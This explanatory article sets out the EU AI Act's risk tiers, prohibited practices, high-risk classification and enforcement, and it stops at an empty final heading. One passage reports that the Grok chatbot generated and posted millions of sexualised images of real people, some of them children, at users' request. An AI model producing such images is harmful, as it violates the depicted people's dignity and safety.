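# How the EU AI Act's risk tiers rank the dangers of AI

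## What the tiers are and how they rank harms

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union regulation that sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose and sets stricter rules for the riskier ones. It bans a short list of practices, puts heavy requirements on a longer list of sensitive uses, requires disclosure in cases such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other AI almost unregulated. Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks and which developers build into many products. The regulation applies directly in all member states and also covers companies elsewhere that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there.

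Three institutions made the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each take a position on the proposal. The three settle a common text in a closed negotiation called the trilogue. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the legal scholar Smuha (2025) traces the project to a 2018 Commission strategy, when the Commission did not yet plan a new law. An expert group then pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding rules and some companies wanted legal certainty, so the Commission changed course and published a blueprint in February 2020.

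The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026 Parliament and the Council amended it through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus, which added bans and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

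### The tiers

Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation, which treats AI systems as products that someone must make safe before selling them. Most duties therefore fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally, such as an employer or a police force. The table sets out the rules of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and the dates that apply after their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, in eight areas from biometrics to justice, that count as high-risk by default.

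| Tier | Example | Main duty | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use AI for this | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk systems | Software that sorts job applications | Meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
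| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; mark AI-generated content | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | None specific to the tier; voluntary codes of conduct | None specific to the tier | No date |
| General-purpose models (separate track) | Large language models | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training content; the most advanced models carry extra duties | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

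The fines separate harms into fewer levels than the tiers do. Breaking a ban carries the higher maximum, and all other breaches share a lower one, so a company that passes off a chatbot as a human risks the same maximum as one that sells an untested hiring system. In both bands, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a prohibited practice and €300 million for any other breach in the table. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The Omnibus extended this limit to firms that have just outgrown that category, except when they break a ban.

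The dates on which rules start to apply are a poorer guide to the ranking. In the original text, the European Parliament and Council brought the bans forward expressly because of the unacceptable risk, so those dates did follow the ranking. Since the Omnibus, the duty to label deepfakes applies sixteen months before the duties on software that sorts job applicants, because technical standards and national authorities were late. A rule may also apply before anyone can enforce it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission gained its powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict them and fine their providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), enforcement of the bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring was to start on the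 same day, shared between the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The first four rows classify systems by their intended purpose, so one piece of software can fall into several rows. Software that infers emotions from faces or voices is illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. Elsewhere it counts as high-risk, and whoever uses it must also tell the people concerned. Such overlaps make it hard to say how many levels there are. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, shows a pyramid of four. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts three, because legal scholars have argued that the transparency duties do not form a separate risk level. Even in the bottom row, every provider and deployer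 must support its staff in learning to understand AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened.

The last row covers general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose and so cannot be classified by use. The 2021 proposal did not cover them. Smuha attributes their inclusion to the boom in generative AI, especially after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The extra duties in this track concern systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This track can apply alongside the tiers to the same product. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model, the model's provider is responsible for the documentation and the copyright policy, while the company selling the tool must meet the high-risk requirements.

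### Risk as probability and severity

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. The relevant harms are those to health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. Article 1 adds democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

The definition leaves open what "combination" means. Multiplication is the obvious candidate. Statisticians call the result expected risk, and for a system that could cause several harms they add up the products:

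Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E and s(E) is its severity. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act's tiers are "severity-first" and do not follow this formula. In their reading, the legislator draws a line based only on how severe the harm would be, and considers probability only for systems above that line.

The two methods can give opposite results, as an invented example shows. System A has a probability of harm of 0.0001 and a severity of 5,000, on an arbitrary scale. System B has a probability of 0.2 and a severity of 10. The products are 0.5 for A and 2 for B. If a regulator sets the cut-off at a product of 1, only B is high-risk, but if the cut-off is a severity of 100, only A is. Under the severity-first method, A's low probability might still move it down a tier in the second step. The regulator never considers B's probability because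 B's severity is below the cut-off, so this method catches rare disasters but misses frequent small injuries.

Three features of the Act support this reading, some more strongly than others. Gasiola and colleagues note that the ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places contains no test of probability. Such systems identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, by matching faces or other bodily traits against a database. The missing test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a camera network that checks every passing face intrudes on the privacy of everyone who walks by. The harm is close to certain, so a legislator who multiplied severity by probability would also rank it high. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people do mention likelihood, which Gasiola and colleagues treat as a second step after judging severity.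 Annex III fits their account best. It lists uses with grave consequences, and only then may a provider show that its particular system poses no significant risk and so leave the tier.

Severity alone does not determine the tier, since the Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions but allows it for medical purposes. In Gasiola and colleagues' account, the legislator also weighs the benefits of the purpose and the cost of regulation to providers, deployers and regulators, then picks the lightest tier that brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. They reconstructed this reasoning after the fact, and they note that neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment nor its 2025 guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk.

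The missing method matters because companies do part of the sorting themselves, and both probability and severity leave them room for interpretation. Suppose a chatbot causes harm in one conversation out of a million. The probability is negligible per conversation, but over ten million conversations in a year, it is almost certain that somebody comes to harm. Severity is also hard to measure, since a loss of privacy often leaves no visible trace and has no obvious unit. An EU court once awarded a man €400 for the unlawful transfer of his personal data to a country outside the EU. But the Commission's impact assessment concluded that the effect on fundamental rights could not be expressed, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues think that interferences with rights can still be ranked by seriousness, and that courts already do this whenever they decide which of two rights prevails.

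They warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider or deployer chooses the interpretation of probability that yields the lowest tier. One way to do this is to collect little data. On a strictly frequentist view, which equates probability with observed frequency, a harm that never appears in the records has probability zero, so its risk is zero however severe the harm would be. A company that takes this view has a reason not to look for harms. Their argument rests on incentives, and they cite no company that has done this. As a remedy, they propose that companies estimate probability under several interpretations. The Act already contains a partial check. A provider who takes an Annex III system out of the high-risk tier must write down the assessment, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities on request. The European Parliament and Council simplified this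 check in 2026 but kept it.

### Military and national security uses

Some of the gravest uses of AI appear in no tier. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private bodies. Purpose again determines whether the Act applies. It covers face-matching software used by the police, because law enforcement and public security are within its scope, but not the same software used by an intelligence service to protect national security. A provider that markets one system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but an army's use of that system for military purposes remains exempt.

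The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power by treaty, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security, including intelligence, to each state alone. The European Parliament and Council gave a further reason for exempting military uses. They wrote in recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI and lethal force. Governments are negotiating rules on autonomous weapons at the UN. The Act also exempts scientific research, for separate reasons.

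### Reasons other than priority

A harm can rank low in the tiers, or be missing from them, for at least four reasons unrelated to how much it matters to anyone, so the tiers don't reliably rank harms by how much the EU fears them.

The clearest of these factors is competence, the EU's legal power to act, and the usual example is the exclusion of military AI. Competence also shapes the rules within the Act. Most of them rest on the EU's power to harmonise the single market, with data protection as a second legal basis for those on certain police uses. Smuha describes two motives behind the law, protecting people and preventing a patchwork of national rules that would hinder trade. Such a law is much better suited to harms from products on the market than to harms from a government's own secret activities.

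Another law may already deal with the harm. The Act leaves EU rules on data protection, consumer protection, employment and product safety in force and adds to them. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council took AI in machinery out of the direct reach of most of the Act, but the same amendment obliges the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery regulation, at a consistent level of protection, by 2 August 2028. Comparing only the two versions of the Act would therefore give the misleading impression that AI in machinery had been demoted.

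Gaps that result from bargaining are harder to identify. Smuha reports that the institutions disagreed on many issues, from the Act's scope to its enforcement, and struggled to compromise. In a package deal, one side may give up a rule it cares about to win another. The trilogue took place behind closed doors and the final text does not show which gaps arose this way, so the earlier positions of the Commission, Council and Parliament are better evidence.

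Finally, some harms are hard to write rules for. Gasiola and colleagues mention the use of AI to build a biological weapon, which has no track record from which to estimate a probability. They also mention the combined effect of social media posts that each do a little damage to a user's mental health, and the wider damage that a tool for scoring CVs might do to society, which an investigator would have to trace through a long chain of decisions. Legislators could list the CV tool itself because it has a purpose and a seller, but a rule against the wider damage would have left inspectors with nothing definite to check.

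## The bans: surveillance, manipulation and sexual deepfakes

Article 5 of the Act lists the prohibited practices. The 2024 text contained eight, and the Digital Omnibus added two. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that Article 5 bans practices rather than technologies.

### The eight bans of 2024

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. The first covers distorting people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the second covers distorting it by taking advantage of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. An app that spots compulsive gamblers and pushes bets at them late at night would probably meet the harm test, since the losses are large and easy to foresee. Most targeted advertising would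 not meet it. An authority does not have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the bans also cover unintended distortion.

The ban on social scoring has a lower threshold, because an authority would have to show unfair treatment but no further damage. Social scoring means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personality. It becomes illegal when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A town that cut someone's housing benefit over unpaid parking fines would risk breaking this rule. Ordinary credit scoring stays legal but counts as high-risk.

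The other five bans apply whether or not anyone can show harm. Nobody may use AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The word "solely" narrows this ban considerably, because software may still support an officer's assessment of someone whom verifiable facts already link to a crime. The Act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. The US company Clearview AI built its database this way. In 2024, before the ban applied, the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

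The ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it does not apply to software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of emails. A separate ban covers the use of biometric data to work out a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Sorting faces by age or hair colour remains legal, and police may label lawfully obtained images.

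The last of the eight bans covers live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. It is the only one that prohibits only the use of the technology, so a company may still sell the equipment. It also has by far the longest list of exceptions.

### When police may identify people live

Police who want to use live identification have to clear several hurdles:

1. **National law.** The member state must have passed a law that permits live identification. Without one, the ban is absolute. States may also set stricter rules than the Act.
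2. **Purpose.** The use must be strictly necessary to find victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or physical safety; or to locate a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.
3. **Preparation.** The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they may register it later.
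4. **Authorisation.** A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit it in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency the police may start at once, but must apply within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop and delete all data and results.
5. **Use.** The system may only confirm the identity of the specific person sought. No decision that harms someone legally may rest on a match alone.
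6. **Reporting.** The police must notify two national authorities of each use, and those authorities report to the Commission every year.

These steps limit whom the police may look for, but the camera still scans everyone who passes. Suppose a court authorises a search for one suspect at a station where 100,000 people pass in a day, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. Even if it recognises the suspect, the police will get about ten false alerts alongside the correct one. The rule against relying on a match alone protects those ten people from an automatic penalty, but an officer could still stop them. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs that can exempt them from parts of these police rules.

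### A face-recognition camera in five settings

The table applies the rules to the same face-matching software in different hands.

| Use | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police match passers-by live in a public square | Prohibited; high-risk if an exception applies | Live identification for law enforcement |
| Police search last month's footage | High-risk | The ban covers only live use |
| A shop compares customers with its own list of shoplifters | High-risk | The ban covers only law enforcement |
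| An intelligence service uses it solely for national security | Outside the Act | National security exclusion |
| A phone unlocks when it recognises its owner | Minimal risk | The software confirms a claimed identity and does not search for an unknown one |

Recital 15 of the Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they say they are, such as face unlock on a phone. The line between live and recorded footage is less clear. The Act counts footage analysed after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place where they were filmed.

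For the shop, privacy law matters more than the AI Act at present. In 2021, the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using face recognition to keep out people with convictions. The Act's high-risk duties will apply only from 2 December 2027, as will its rule that police must obtain authorisation to search recorded footage for a suspect. Until then, the Act barely regulates how police use the camera's recordings, though it already bans them from using the camera live.

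### The dispute over live identification

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained only four bans: subliminal manipulation, exploitation of age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live identification by police. It already allowed police to use live identification in some cases, including searches for suspects in 32 kinds of crime. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public spaces.

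In December 2022 the Council extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. But the governments insisted on keeping the police exceptions to the ban on live identification in public spaces, and wanted to add one for threats to critical infrastructure. In June 2023 Parliament instead voted to ban live identification in public spaces for everyone, including shops, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Its text allowed searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a court's permission. It also added the bans on crime prediction, scraping, emotion recognition and inferring sensitive traits. Centre-right members tried to restore exceptions for police in the plenary vote and lost.

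The December 2023 compromise gave the governments their exceptions. Parliament got a shorter list of crimes, a higher sentencing threshold and most of its new bans, several in weaker form. Emotion recognition stayed legal for police and border guards. The ban on crime prediction was narrowed to predictions based solely on profiling, and searches of recorded footage were classed as high-risk instead of being largely banned.

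Civil society groups attacked the result. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an alliance of digital rights organisations, objected that the EU had for the first time taken steps to legalise live face recognition across its territory. Amnesty International argued that no exception is acceptable because no safeguard can prevent the technology's harm to human rights. Access Now, another digital rights group, criticised the lack of protection for migrants, since the Act bans emotion recognition in an office but not in an asylum interview. The groups also saw little difference between live and retrospective use, because someone who goes to a protest or meets a journalist has as much reason to fear being identified a week later as on the spot.

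The governments replied that police need the technology in rare, serious cases, such as a terrorist threat or an abducted child, and that courts would control it. For migration, the legislators put many border and asylum systems on the high-risk list instead of banning them. They treated live use more severely because, according to recital 32, its effects are immediate and there is little opportunity to check or correct a result. This is a fair argument about mistakes, but it does not address the objection about protesters, because a correct match harms them just as much.

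This line soon mattered in Hungary, where parliament passed a law in March 2025 that, according to the law journal eucrim, lets police use face recognition against suspects in all petty offences. These include attending a banned assembly, which carries a fine of up to €500. The government intended to treat Budapest Pride as such an assembly. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch pointed out that prosecuting misdemeanours is not among the exceptions for live use. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* called the planned system real-time identification and therefore a direct breach of Article 5. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* quoted a more cautious Commission spokesperson, who said that legality under the Act would depend on whether the police worked in real time or retrospectively. The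 Act forbade live use outright, but no specific duty in it yet applied to searches of recordings, which were still subject to data protection law and the right to assembly.

### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

At a consultation in May 2025, most member states saw no need to change the list of bans, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). One suggested banning AI for developing malware, but the Commission thought that other EU laws covered the risk well enough. The Commission considers a new ban only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and other legislation leaves a gap. A very serious harm can therefore stay off the list if other laws already cover it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not change Article 5, which contains the bans.

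From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the people shown were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. X restricted the feature in January 2026, and the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Early that year, several political groups in Parliament and several governments proposed adding a ban on AI systems that produce such images to the Omnibus. The final text, adopted in June, refers to the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems without naming Grok, and nudification apps had existed for years. But the timing suggests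 that the Grok scandal led to the ban.

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, generates or alters realistic material showing their intimate parts or showing them engaged in sexually explicit activity. A separate ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent, with exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

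Providers may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, such as a typical nudification app. They also may not sell a general image generator that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material from it without significant technical modification. The European Parliament and Council list examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents such output or makes it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

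Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends only on what it uses the system for. An advertising agency that makes product photos with an image generator that lacks safeguards does not break the ban, even though the provider does. If the agency's staff get around a generator's strong safeguards to undress a colleague in a photo, the agency breaks the ban and the provider probably does not. Only professional users count as deployers, so a teenager who undresses a classmate in a photo at home is probably outside this ban, though not outside criminal law, and the provider of the app remains responsible.

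The new bans target a kind of output, whereas most of the earlier ones target something that a company or an authority does to people, such as scoring or watching them. A provider can break the new bans through poor safeguards alone. They also moved a harm up the ranking. Until 2026, the Act's main specific rule for a sexual deepfake was the duty to label it as artificial, the same as for a fake video of a politician singing. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026), its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that being transparent about such images "is not nearly enough".

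The ban does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, although many of the requests to Grok in the scandal that led to the ban were for pictures of women in bikinis. Legislators limited the scope partly to protect freedom of expression, which is also why cartoonish depictions remain legal.

Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the file with Arba Kokalari, nevertheless said, "Now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). *Targeted and Ignored*, an audit published two months earlier by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), gives reason for doubt. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" is a broad term, and they found live manipulated images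 of eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudification tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. They want the ban to cover such pages and the misuse of models that anyone can download. They note that most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites, which a fine based on turnover may not deter.

### Enforcement so far

By early 2026, a year after the original bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under Article 5. The Forum dates the start of enforcement to August 2025, when the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply, while the European Commission dates it to August 2026, when the authorities gained their powers to investigate. Many member states had not named their authorities by May 2026.

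The EU's AI Office and national authorities split enforcement of the bans. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large platforms. Grok on X fits both descriptions. A national authority handles a small nudification site that runs on someone else's model, and some countries divide that work further. A bill in Ireland would have the employment regulator enforce the ban on workplace emotion recognition and would assign other bans to the central bank, the media regulator or the data protection authority.

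When the deepfake bans took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It announced no case under Article 5. People can now complain to the authorities about a banned system or go directly to court. The Commission's guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

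## The high-risk list: products and decisions about people

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, most of which involve decisions about people.

### AI in regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists 20 product safety laws. Where one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product before sale, AI is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it. For example, software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger is a safety component, while software that looks for tumours in scans can itself be a medical device.

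The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by the eleven laws in Section A of the annex, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices, on top of the requirements in those laws. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and, since 2026, machinery. Almost none of the Act applies directly to these products, so the EU writes corresponding requirements into each sector's own rules. The braking software of a self-driving car may therefore be high-risk, but its maker's duties are set out in vehicle law.

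### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III covers only specific uses within its eight areas, so AI used in a school or a police station is high-risk under this route only if that particular use is listed. The table pairs a listed use in each area with a similar unlisted one. Most of the examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

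| Area | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Finding a fugitive on camera by gait | Following a person by a red scarf |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the water supply | Software solely for cybersecurity |
| Education | Grading university students | A language app that leads to no qualification |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Helping an applicant improve a CV |
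| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Predicting who will become a victim of crime | Predicting where crime will happen |
| Migration | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Checking travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge interpret the law | Planning the logistics of an election campaign |

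Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider gives it in its instructions, advertising and contracts. If a provider presents an AI assistant as broadly useful and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the assistant as intended for those uses too. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exempt the assistant if the advertising shows recruiters using it to sort CVs. Having a human make the final decision does not exempt a system either, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

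### The exit in Article 6(3)

A provider can take an Annex III system out of the tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a report.
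- It looks for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh grades, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The European Commission treats these conditions as the only test, so a system that meets one may leave the high-risk tier even if some risk remains. But it reads the conditions narrowly. Software that files visa documents in fixed folders can leave the tier, but not if it also labels documents as more or less useful, because the labels influence the official who reads them. A provider also cannot avoid the tier by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules, since the Commission judges the modules together if their joint output influences a decision.

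A system on the list that profiles people always stays in the high-risk tier. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting which employees will resign is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily. The rule also protects the people who make the decisions. A tool that audits anonymised hiring records for bias may leave the tier, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

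The provider judges all this itself, and nobody has to approve its judgment before the product goes on sale. Authorities can later overrule the provider, order it to meet the high-risk requirements, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

### The duties and who checks them

A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data and check it for bias. It must write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and a way for humans to intervene, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep the logs for at least six months. Public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score loan applicants, must also assess the effect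 on fundamental rights before they first use the system.

In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the same label that toys and electrical goods carry. A company can sell software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan without any outside approval, although national authorities may inspect it afterwards. In the eighth area, biometrics, an outside assessor must examine the system unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. For AI in products under Section A, the check is part of the assessment that the product law already requires.

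### Two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives recruiters a list of the five best candidates. The tool is high-risk by default because recruitment is a listed use. It cannot be exempted, because its ranking influences who gets an interview and because scoring candidates on their skills and past jobs is profiling. The European Commission reaches the same conclusion about a nearly identical tool, even though the recruiters in its example can override the ranking.

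The company must therefore meet the provider's duties, check its own compliance and register the tool in the EU database. An employer that buys the tool must tell its staff's representatives and applicants that it uses it. A rejected applicant may ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. These rules apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

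A second company sells software that only detects whether an application is in German, French or Polish and forwards it to a recruiter who reads that language. Sorting applications is a listed use, but this task is narrow and procedural. The closest example in the European Commission's draft is software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, which can fall outside the high-risk tier. The company must document its reasoning and register the tool, but avoids the other high-risk duties. If the company adds a score for how fluently each applicant writes, the tool becomes high-risk.

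An employer can also become a provider without building anything. If it ranks applicants with a general chatbot whose provider has excluded recruitment, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and takes on a provider's duties under Article 25. Small firms that paste CVs into a chatbot may not realise this.

### How many systems are high-risk

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tested this estimate by applying the draft law to 106 AI systems that companies used. It classified 18% as high-risk and could not place 40%, so the true share could have been from 18% to 58%.

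A later study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the final Act to 628 German startups. Researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the startups' websites and product materials. A language model classified each use, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers could not place 69 startups. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. High-risk startups were especially common in health, transport and human resources.

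The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German AI startups. However, the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted a startup as high-risk if any one of its uses was. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one such use, those uses would make up about 6% of all the uses collected, which is within the Commission's range. The study does show that between 23% and 34% of the startups will have to deal with the high-risk rules, depending on how the 69 unclear cases are classified.

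The researchers found no startup with a prohibited system. This is weak evidence that the bans affect nobody, because companies rarely advertise illegal products on their websites.

How well companies classify their own systems matters as much as how many systems are high-risk. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large multinational company an online questionnaire that led them through the Act's categories. They watched 11 employees work and let the other 67 work alone. Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question that decides the Annex I route, which asks whether another EU law covers the product and requires an outside assessment. Participants also struggled with the term "safety component", and several considered how someone might misuse their system when asked about its intended use.

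Schnitzer and colleagues saw such misunderstandings lead to wrong classifications but give no error rate. The participants all worked for one company and had help that the Act does not offer, such as worked examples, which they consulted more than the legal text. People without such help would probably do worse. On the other hand, the researchers collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines on high-risk systems.

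### Self-assessment and its critics

This exemption did not exist in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which classified every system with a listed use as high-risk. Companies objected that compliance would cost as much for a program that removes duplicate applications as for one that rejects applicants. A study for the Commission's impact assessment, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe cites, put the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product of a company with 50 employees.

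Parliament and the Council both wanted to exempt some systems on the high-risk list. Parliament's version would have required a provider to notify an authority, which would then have had three months to object. The final law contains no such waiting period. In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations urged the legislators to drop the exemption, arguing that it lets companies with a financial interest in the answer decide whether the law applies to them. That autumn, Parliament's own legal service also criticised a draft of the exemption for giving developers too much discretion.

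The final text addresses part of this criticism. Under the profiling rule, most tools that score people stay in the high-risk tier, and the public register lists the systems that have left it. But a provider that wrongly believes its product has no listed use won't register it, so the register will miss many honest mistakes as well as deliberate "risk hacking".

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the European Parliament and Council kept it because they considered it crucial for public accountability. But they deleted two items from the form, including the summary of why the provider considers its system harmless. Outsiders can now see which of the four conditions a provider relies on but must ask an authority or the provider for the reasons.

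### Social media feeds and the case against fixed lists

In 2023 Parliament also tried to add the recommender systems of the largest social networks, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These algorithms choose which posts people see, and Parliament argued that their reach lets them shape public opinion and elections. The final Annex III does not include them. It lists AI intended to influence how people vote, but an ordinary feed is not intended to do that, even if it affects their votes.

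The negotiators published no reason for leaving the feeds out, but the most likely one is that the Digital Services Act already requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommender systems. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council made that law's risk assessments and audits the starting point for judging any AI built into such platforms. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the EU considers the feeds harmless.

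In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argues more generally that much of the Act is not risk-based, although it is presented that way. Its categories are closed and fixed in advance, rest on little empirical evidence and leave no room to weigh a system's risks against its benefits. For instance, a hiring tool that discriminates less than the recruiters it assists carries the same duties as one that discriminates more.

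Gasiola and colleagues think the legislators did consider benefits when they drew up the tiers. That answers Ebers only in part, because the legislators weighed whole categories rather than individual systems. A better defence of the list is legal certainty. A startup can check whether its product is on the list before it spends money on development. A case-by-case comparison of risks and benefits would require data that rarely exist before a product is in use, and it would give companies even more room to choose a convenient answer.

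The studies suggest that the list provides less certainty than this defence assumes, since trained reviewers could not place 11% of the startups. But a case-by-case test would probably leave even more of them in doubt. The Commission must also review the list every year and may add, amend or remove uses without a new law, and Ebers himself thinks the Act contains the tools to fix the problem.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

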